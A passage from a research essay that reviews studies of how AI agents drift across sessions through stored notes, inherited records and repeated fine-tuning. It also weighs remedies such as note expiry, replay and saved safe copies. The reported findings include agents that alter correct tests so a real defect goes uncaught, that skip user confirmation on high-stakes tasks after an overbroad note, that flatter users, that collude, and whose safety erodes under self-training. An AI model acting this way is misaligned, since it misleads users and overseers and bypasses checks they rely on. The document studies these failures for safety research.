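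Tallam tested a partial reset in a small experiment. An agent running GPT-4.1 mini had a self-description with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam changed this to a decisive style with few caveats, let the agent build up a memory of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original self-description but kept the memory. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited self-description and the memory, and 5.4 after the restoration, so $(5.4 - 2.0)/(7.0 - 2.0)$, or 68%, of the shift remained.

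The experiment had only five test tasks, and the memory may not have preserved the effect of the edited self-description. Users who reward speed could push an agent toward speed whatever its self-description was, and Tallam didn't build up the same memory under the original self-description. In a second test with two other models, the answers also stayed far from the original ones after the restoration. But the memory in that test contained only generic technical questions and answers, and Tallam acknowledges that any change to the context might move answers that far.

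### Personal habits in professional work

Notes can also affect unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 105 scenarios in which an agent had to run a software tool for a professional task and choose the tool's settings. The agent's memory described the user's private life. In one scenario, the memory included the user's habit of skimming novels, and the agent had to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalog.

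Eight models did each task with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that all reflected one trait, such as impatience or thrift. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings that moved in the harmful direction compared with the run with no memories, so the rate for that run is zero by definition. If one of a tool's four critical settings gets worse, the rate is 0.25. The neutral memories show how much changes merely because the agent has a memory.

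The degradation rate was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories, depending on the model, and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones. Dabas and colleagues first placed all the memories word for word in the agent's instructions, so the model could see that each concerned private life. They then had a simulated user mention the same preferences in conversation and let one of three widely used memory systems (Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem) decide what to store and retrieve. With all three systems, the rates stayed well above those for neutral memories. The systems often left out that a preference concerned private life when they stored it, so the agent later received it as a general instruction.

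These rates don't indicate how often this happens in practice, because a language model rewrote the scenarios over several rounds to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The memories also sometimes used the same words as the tool's settings. When the researchers gave each scenario memories from another scenario with the same trait and no shared words, the effect was 85 percent as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 percent as large for GPT-5.4.

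Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still above the 0.07 with neutral memories. In Llama 3.3 70B, the biased memories moved the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be impatient or thrifty. Steering the activations in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. Both recoveries depended on outside help, which the agent would need on every call because the memory stays in place.

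### Flattery across sessions

Zhang and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, with and without memory. They used 200 questions from *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark in which the user's stored beliefs could lead a model to agree when it should answer objectively. Averaged over six models, 19.3 percent of answers were sycophantic without memory and roughly 37.5 to 44.9 percent with it, depending on which of four memory systems the agent used. Averaging the paper's results for individual models gives slightly higher rates with memory, 39.8 to 45.1 percent, but the rate about doubled either way.

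The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen 3 8B rose from 30.5 percent to between 76.5 and 90 percent, while GPT-5.1 rose from 2.5 to about 8 percent.

The measured rate of sycophancy without memory may be too high. In *PersistBench*'s control experiment, about 30 percent of answers still failed when the models had no memories. The judge saw the stored beliefs in both conditions, so it may have marked down answers for agreeing with a belief the model had never seen. If the judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also saw the stored beliefs, memory may account for more of the sycophancy than the averages suggest.

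In that benchmark, researchers chose the beliefs that went into memory. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) instead let agents write their own notes after harmless conversations. One of their tests closely matches the novelist's case. A user described a painful event, asked for kindness rather than advice, and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurts. In a new session with the notes in its context, the model compared two poems, the weaker of which was supposedly the user's. The notes raised the rate of preferring the weaker poem by 26 to 35 percentage points in all five Claude models tested. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred it in 84 percent of pairs with the notes and 52.5 percent without them.

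Memory can also reduce drift. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, argues that agents tend to choose actions that make sense locally but lead away from the overall goal, and that storing a statement of the goal reduces this drift. If the novelist's request for candid criticism were stored in a note, a summary that dropped the request would matter less, because the software could load the note again.

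But such a note may push the assistant past its default instead of restoring it. Liang and colleagues also had users describe harm from uncritical feedback, such as failing an exam after too much reassurance. When the user's poem was the stronger of a pair, Claude Opus 4.7 preferred it only 24 percent of the time with notes from these conversations, compared with 55 percent without notes. The five models claimed to find flaws in at most 4 percent of sound arguments without notes, but four of them did so in 46 to 65 percent with notes. The reminder inserted into the coding sessions also overshot the default, though these notes would do so in every session that loaded them.

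### What agents write about routine tasks

A note can also turn permission for one task into permission for everything. Liang and colleagues had agents do 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note. In new sessions, the agents then faced 300 simulated high-stakes tasks in which they should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

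Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped this step in less than 1 percent of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 percent and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but they had about as much effect on tasks from everyday life. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out harm, so the rates in ordinary use may be lower.

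Much of the problem arises when the agent writes the note. In one note, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A judge model rated 93 percent of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. Agents given the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note acted unsafely less often, in 10 to 60 percent of runs. But for three of the five models, transcripts did about as much harm as notes on tasks where the agent worked through a batch of already reviewed decisions. A transcript contains the user's original request in full, so in those cases the agent must have applied the request too broadly when reading it.

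Salle and colleagues found that summaries within a session tend to lose instructions about how to work. These notes instead kept the instruction but lost its limits. For example, the novelist might ask for gentle comments on one chapter after a bad week, and the note might say only that the novelist prefers gentle comments.

### Continuing another agent's work

An agent can also take over a record that a different agent left behind. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated hedge fund. The instructions told the model to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions, and no stock served both goals. Drift at step $t$ was

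$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ the money in stocks that serve the other one, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the whole budget. If 80 percent of the budget is in the right stocks and 20 percent in the wrong ones, drift is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. The reference point is the assigned goal, not the trained assistant.

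GPT-4o mini, from 2024, drifted over 30 steps of pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 235B, showed little or no drift.

The newer models were then given the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and they continued it for 10 steps under the same pressure. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it. In a harder test, the goal changed after 32 steps from cutting emissions to making a profit, and GPT-4o mini ran the agent through the change before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps.

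Some of this drift was in the portfolio rather than in the models' behavior, because a new session doesn't undo an agent's earlier actions, even if the agent has no memory of them. A model that took over inherited the stocks its predecessor had bought, which counted as drift until it sold them. In the harder test, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks.

GPT-5.1's return to the goal comes close to spontaneous recovery, because the record of drift and the pressure were still in the context and nobody corrected the model. But the instructions still stated the goal, and another model had produced the drift. The result is better evidence that GPT-5.1 follows its instructions despite a misleading record than that post-training pulls it back.

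A model's own record can also outweigh a change in its instructions. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

Results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, models were instructed to put insured patients first and pressured to go by medical need instead. When models continued a drifted record there, only Qwen still showed notable drift. All these tests put the inherited record in the context as a full transcript, so they show how a record can affect a model once it is loaded, but not what a memory system would have kept of it.

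Goals can also pass through stored memory. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that some aligned agents acted on goals left in memory by an earlier misaligned session, in some cases after 100 unrelated sessions.

### Does drift build up from session to session?

The worked case for a single conversation, with its invented push of 0.1 a turn, pull of 0.2 and level of 0.5, can also show when carrying something over leads to unlimited drift. Five turns leave $0.8^5$, or about a third, of the distance to that level. A session of five turns that starts at drift $S$ therefore ends at

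$$E = 0.5 - 0.33\,(0.5 - S)$$

A session with a clean start begins at $S = 0$ and ends at 0.34. If memory carries over half of the drift, the next session starts at 0.17 and ends at 0.39, and the end value settles at 0.40 in later sessions. If memory carries over all of it, the sessions behave like one long conversation and approach 0.50. The table also shows the case without a pull.

| Carried into the next session | Drift at the end of later sessions, pull of 0.2 | Drift at the end of later sessions, no pull |
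|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Half of the drift | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| All of the drift | 0.50 | grows by 0.50 each session |

If trained dispositions pull a perturbed model back, adding memory alone leaves drift bounded, at no more than the level it would reach in a single endless conversation. Without that pull, drift stays bounded only if each new session clears part of it.

This calculation treats memory as a starting point that the pull then acts on. But the software may load the notes again in every session, which makes them part of the push. Suppose each session leaves a note that adds 0.02 to the push per turn. The level is the push divided by the pull, so it rises by $0.02/0.2 = 0.1$ a session, without limit. After 20 sessions the push is 0.5 and the level is 2.5. Even if all other drift were cleared between sessions, drift at the end of each five-turn session would still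 rise by about 0.07 from one session to the next.

Each new note might also add less to the push than the one before. If the first adds 0.02, the second 0.01, and so on, halving each time, the push never exceeds 0.14 and the level never exceeds 0.7. The question for a real agent is therefore whether its hundredth session adds as much to the push as its first.

The experiments address different parts of this calculation. Tallam's test and the inherited trading records come closest to the carry-over case, since they start a model from an already disturbed state. The tool-drift and sycophancy experiments show that notes can add to the push, but they compare behavior with and without a fixed set of memories. Dabas and colleagues varied the share of biased memories and found that a small fraction could cause nearly the maximum drift, which suggests that later notes of the same kind add little.

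The best evidence on repeated sessions comes from another experiment by Liang and colleagues. Their agents repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was correct, and kept a note about it. The agents were then given correct tests that had caught a real defect, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 3 percent of runs without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect. That rose to 54 percent after one repair session and 82 percent after ten. The first session added 51 percentage points and the next nine added 28 in total, so the effect seems to grow more slowly over time, although any percentage has to level off as it nears 100.

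Two other studies let agents accumulate experience in memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45 percent after it had gathered strategies from its own work, and the rate at which it carried them out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The study measured the agent only before and after, so it doesn't show whether the rise was leveling off. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked agents as they worked and found a sustained increase in attack success as they stored records of carrying out harmful tasks. This is the closest match to a push that grows over time. Records of refusing such tasks made the agents safer but less useful, so what an agent stores can also push it back toward safe behavior.

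None of these studies measured the push, the pull, the share of drift that memory carries over or the amount that each session adds. To measure them, researchers could run the same agent for many sessions, record its behavior at the start and end of each, and sometimes run a copy with its memory cleared. Comparing the agent with the copy would show how much of the drift came from memory.

Deleting old notes would limit a growing push. If the software removed each note after ten sessions, the notes in the example could never add more than 0.2, and the level would stop at 1.5. Lam and colleagues propose a gradual version, which gives each note a weight of

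$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

and discards or archives it when the weight falls below a threshold. Here $\eta$ sets how fast notes expire and $\kappa$ the shape of the decline. However, $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the system last retrieved the note, not since the agent wrote it. The novelist's assistant would probably retrieve a note about the writer's sensitivity to criticism for every new chapter, so that note would never expire.

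## When the weights keep changing after deployment

If an assistant drifts in use but its weights stay fixed, closing the chat restores the version its developer tested. For an agent with a memory, deleting its notes does the same. If a system keeps training on what it encounters in use, however, a new session starts from the latest weights, so each update changes the version that a reset restores.

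Few systems seem to work this way so far. *Learning on the Job* reported in 2026 that developers rarely or never update an agent's weights after deployment. In a slower, more familiar version of the process, a company fine-tunes a model for one purpose after another, each time starting from the previous result.

### How small updates add up

In the worked case, still with invented numbers, the novelist's assistant drifts to 0.5 in a long chat and its pull holds it there. Suppose the developer retrains it every night on that day's chats, and each update moves its starting point by a tenth of the drift, or 0.05. The next morning, a new chat opens at 0.05 instead of zero. The pull is now toward 0.05 too, because it comes from the current weights.

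Let $R_n$ be the starting point after $n$ updates, measured from the assistant as the developer first released it:

$$R_{n+1} = R_n + 0.05\,s_n$$

Here $s_n$ is $+1$ if the update goes toward flattery and $-1$ if it goes the other way. If all of the first 100 updates go toward flattery, the starting point moves by 5.0, ten times the drift that one chat can produce. If the directions are random, most steps cancel and the typical distance is $0.05 \times \sqrt{100}$, or 0.5. The typical distance reaches 5.0 after 10,000 random updates, so randomness slows the growth but doesn't limit it.

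The novelist's assistant is probably closer to the first case, since writers who want praise push it in the same direction every day. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would find a difference of 0.05 each time, which might be too small to notice.

### Drift as diffusion

The random case is a diffusion process. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a model of this kind and attributes it to Lam and colleagues, who proposed the expiry weights for agents' notes. In this model, an agent's behavior diverges at a rate proportional to the variance of its experiences, and the divergence becomes marked after about 1,000 interactions, which Chu calls an order-of-magnitude estimate. Lam and colleagues were writing about memory and had no measurements, so we can't use the number to estimate how fast weights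 would drift.

In its simplest form, a diffusion model makes the average squared distance after $n$ interactions

$$\mathbb{E}[D_n^2] = \sigma^2 n$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of one step. The formula requires the steps to be independent of one another, equally large on average, and without a preferred direction. It also requires that nothing pull the agent back. With these assumptions, an agent that reaches a given distance after 1,000 interactions would take 4,000 if each step were half as large.

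An agent's experiences are unlikely to be independent, because its behavior influences what people ask of it next. We also can't use the drift model to test for a pull, because it assumes there is none. With a pull, the spread would eventually stop growing, as in the continuous-time equation from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*.

*Agent Drift* (2026) reports a very different pattern in a simulation of 847 workflows. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then sped up. A stability score fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100 and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Diffusion would slow down instead, covering only about a quarter as much distance between interactions 300 and 400 as in the first 100. Both patterns follow from the modelers' assumptions. Few existing measurements could decide between them, and Chu found that none of ten agent security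 benchmarks tests threats that build up across sessions.

### One harmless task after another

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three assistants on four harmless datasets, one after another, then measured the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests. The datasets covered general instructions (Dolly), school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension.

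Bach and colleagues base their explanation on elasticity, describing the pretraining data as pulling on the model with a force proportional to the dataset's size. The elasticity theorem doesn't establish such a force, but they add a more testable idea, that some training examples do much more harm than others. They measured each example's gradient norm, which is how strongly it pushes the weights, and trained on 3,000 Dolly examples chosen in different ways. For Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1 percent to 18.4 percent with the highest-norm examples, 12.7 percent with random ones, and 5.8 percent with examples near the middle.

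The examples with the strongest effect contained nothing harmful. They were mostly short-answer tasks such as classification, and their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 for the middle group. An assistant trained to explain itself assigns low probability to a bare one-word answer, so learning to give one takes a large change. Refusals are also wordy and explanatory, so training on bare answers may weaken them too.

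The earlier guess that fine-tuning the novelist's assistant on invoices would disturb it only mildly may therefore be wrong. If the training answers are terse, Bach and colleagues' results suggest that invoices could be among the more damaging kinds of harmless data.

Bach and colleagues also measured how far the trained models were from the pretrained model and the original assistant. After training on the hardest-pushing examples, Qwen's KL divergence was 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the original assistant. After training on the middle group, it was 0.18 and 0.17, and Llama showed the same pattern. The hardest-pushing examples therefore left the models closer to pretraining, as elasticity predicts. But without the original assistant's own distance from the pretrained model, we can't say how far either group moved it toward that model. Ordinary learning could also explain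 the result, because a pretrained model favors long, polite answers less than the assistant does and so already resembles the terse data more. The researchers also tested more directly whether the gradients tended to point from the assistant's weights back toward the pretrained ones. They found a slight difference between the two groups, and only in the last layer.

Their remedy is to leave the damaging examples out. For each batch, the method

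- calculates the loss of every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the average, which removes about a third of them,
- calculates the gradient norms of the rest,
- trains only on the fifth of the batch whose norms are closest to the median.

Averaged over the four stages of training, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
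|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random sample of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original assistant | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Selection by gradient norm | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selection worked much better than random sampling, so training on less data doesn't explain the improvement. Limiting the size of large gradients, a standard technique, only lowered Qwen2.5's rate to 31.2 percent. The penalty in the third row, which raises the training loss as the model's outputs move away from the original assistant's, is the closest thing to an artificial pull, but it hardly helped. That would make sense if the researchers computed it on the training tasks, because harmless tasks contain nothing to refuse, and a model can match the original assistant on them while losing its refusals.

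The averages don't show whether safety fell with every task, leveled off or partly recovered. Llama's rate under ordinary fine-tuning has a standard deviation of 22.5 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between the four stages. Task order also seems to matter a lot. When they moved the medical questions ahead of the mathematics, Llama's rate with random sampling was 7.8 percent instead of 31.9 percent. Some of that gap may be chance, but it suggests that the number of updates poorly predicts how much safety a model has lost.

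Selecting training examples slows the damage but doesn't stop it. Bach and colleagues also estimated the size of the safety basin that Peng and colleagues had described. After one round on Dolly, Qwen2.5 kept 83 percent of its original score when trained on the middle group of examples and 73 percent when trained on random ones. If every later update kept the same share, which nobody has tested, ten updates would leave 16 percent of the original score with the middle group and 4 percent with random examples.

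### Agents that write their own training data

Some systems choose or write their own training data, whereas in repeated fine-tuning people choose each dataset. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested several such systems for misevolution, its term for an agent's self-improvement going wrong in unintended ways. One was Absolute Zero, in which a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them, while a Python interpreter checks the results. The paper compared four released models with the versions they started from.

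| Starting model | Safe answers on HarmBench | Safe answers on HEx-PHI | Refusals of requests for malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

HarmBench and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful requests. Safety fell in every comparison, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. To track the decline, the researchers repeated the self-training with the two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. The fitted curve sloped downward, and they describe the erosion as gradual and cumulative. They report no return toward the starting level.

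These models are a weak test of whether post-training pulls a model back, because they weren't very safe to begin with. The two without "Coder" in their names are pretrained models that were never trained as assistants, and about a third of their initial answers were unsafe. Their decline also can't be elasticity, because they began at their pretraining distribution and moved away from it.

The same paper tested two systems that are closer to a finished assistant. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct also became less safe after training on planning tasks from environments that a language model had generated. SEAgent, which operates a computer and picks its training tasks based on its recent failures, completed unsafe actions in 55.3 percent of tests after self-training, up from 39.5 percent. On phishing websites, which the original agent tended to avoid clicking on, the rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent.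 The rate fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent on CAPTCHAs but rose in most other categories.

A plausible reason for the decline is that these training loops reward only finished tasks. Absolute Zero rewards the model for inventing tasks at the right level of difficulty and for solving them, so it never rewards refusing. When a loop doesn't exercise a behavior, nothing in the training prevents updates that improve other skills from weakening it.

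### Loops that leave the weights alone

Other studies of self-improving agents do not test changing weights. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that abandon their training after deployment in a self-reinforcing shift, but its experiments keep the weights fixed and put the agent's history in the prompt.

They gave models a choice between solving a problem directly, which was cheap, and using a coding tool, which cost more but was more accurate on hard problems. In round $r$, a model first worked through $r$ easy problems, for which it didn't need the tool, and then faced the hard ones. Two versions of Qwen3 4B had extra training to use the tool, one through DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and one through GRPO, which learns from rewards. These are the shares of hard problems on which each model used the tool:

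| Round | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B with DPO | Qwen3 4B with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 45.9% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% |

None of the models returned to its starting level. The version with reward training ended up using the tool less than the version without it, so reward training didn't create a pull that lasted even five problems. GPT-4.1 mini leveled off and regained a few points, which could be chance.

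The results fit a tipping point less well. A shift that reinforces itself should speed up, but the largest drops came in the first two rounds and the later ones were mostly smaller. Han and colleagues place the sharpest drop between rounds 2 and 3, which doesn't match their own table. Skipping a tool is also a mild failure, so the experiment is stronger evidence about habits than about safety.

Their other experiment had eight copies of Qwen3 8B decide, over three rounds, whether to collude. The colluders' capital grew by a fifth if enough of them colluded and shrank by a fifth if too few did. Training against collusion lowered the initial rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent in one version of the game. Collusion then climbed again when two or four colluders were enough. When it took six or eight, early failures discouraged it. In those games, the payoff held the agents back, not their training.

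*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* most directly tests whether safety comes back. Seven models collected notes only from harmless household tasks, and the researchers measured the attack success rate every 20 steps. The rate rose quickly and stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. The notes themselves caused the increase, since replacing them with extra instructions of the same length left the rate near its initial level. For GPT-4o on web tasks, the rate was 37 percent at first, 51 percent with the notes and 38 percent with the extra instructions.

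These agents would still recover completely if someone deleted their notes. Systems that have trained on their experience cannot be reset this way, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they are pulled back more strongly toward their original behavior. None of the models in these studies, with fixed or changing weights, returned to its original level of safety by itself.

### Training on one's own output

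A lasting pull is still plausible. If a model writes its own training data, the data should resemble what the model already does, so a well-behaved assistant might reinforce its good behavior with every update.

If the model trains on everything it writes, this doesn't quite follow. Training raises the probability of each sampled output $y$ along the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid c)$, and averaged over the model's own outputs that gradient is

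$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid c) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid c) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A model trained on its own output learns nothing on average, because the data already match its predictions. This protects it from systematic drift, which is consistent with Bach and colleagues' finding that the examples with the smallest gradients did the least damage. But it doesn't return the model to its earlier behavior. If the novelist's assistant now gives unreserved praise 70 percent of the time, training on its own output leaves the rate at 70 percent on average. Randomness in the samples acts like the random updates in the worked case.

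A lasting pull therefore needs a filter that keeps some outputs and discards others, and the direction of the pull depends on which outputs the filter favors. Suppose the assistant gives unreserved praise 20 percent of the time and a mixed verdict otherwise, and the filter keeps every mixed verdict but only half of the praise. If the model learns the filtered data exactly, praise falls to 11 percent after one round and 6 percent after two. If filtering by users' ratings instead keeps all the praise but only half of the mixed verdicts, praise rises to 33 percent after one round, 50 percent after two, and 67 percent after three.

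If the model filters its own output, its standards change along with its behavior. An assistant that has begun to flatter may also begin to rate flattery highly, in which case the filter reinforces the drift. To keep pulling toward the original assistant, the filter has to stay fixed, for example as a frozen copy of that assistant or a written set of rules. Such a filter corrects the model from outside, even if no person is involved.

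The evidence for self-reinforcement is thin. The best evidence comes from the agents with fixed weights that became safer but less useful after storing records of their own refusals. In Absolute Zero, the filter checked whether code ran correctly, and safety declined.

### Mixing the original alignment data into each update

Developers can also deliberately pull a model back toward its trained dispositions. Continual learning, the study of how models learn new tasks without losing old ones, commonly uses replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into each new dataset. To apply this to alignment, developers would include in each update some of the data that first taught the assistant to refuse harmful requests or criticize honestly.

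In the worked case, suppose every update still pushes the starting point by 0.05, but replay removes a tenth of the distance it has already moved:

$$R_{n+1} = R_n + 0.05 - 0.1\,R_n$$

The starting point then settles at 0.5 instead of reaching 5.0 after 100 updates. If replay removes only a hundredth, the starting point settles at 5.0 and has moved by about 3.2 after 100 updates. Replay can therefore limit drift while the developer continues it, if it is strong enough relative to the push.

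The experiments support this only indirectly. Llama 2 stayed in its safety basin when Peng and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of safe and harmful examples, but they ran only one round of training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tried a short phase of safety training after self-training, and the smaller Qwen2.5 model's share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, compared with 64.0 percent before self-training. The paper calls this insufficient, but HarmBench has 400 requests, so the remaining gap is five answers and could easily be chance. Bach and colleagues wanted a method that needs no safety data, so they didn't test replay. A direct test would run dozens of updates with and without replay and measure safety after each one.

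Replay would also protect only the behaviors that the stored data cover. Replaying refusals, for example, would do nothing to prevent flattery. Mixing good examples with bad ones can hide misbehavior that still appears when a prompt resembles the bad data.

The remaining safeguard is to keep old versions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends that developers log every change a system makes to itself, test each new version before it goes live, and store known safe copies. Loading a stored copy is still a complete reset, but it discards everything the system has learned since. The novelist's developer would lose one night's training if they noticed the flattery after the first update, but a hundred nights' if they noticed it after the hundredth, so developers need to test each version against the original release as well as the previous one.
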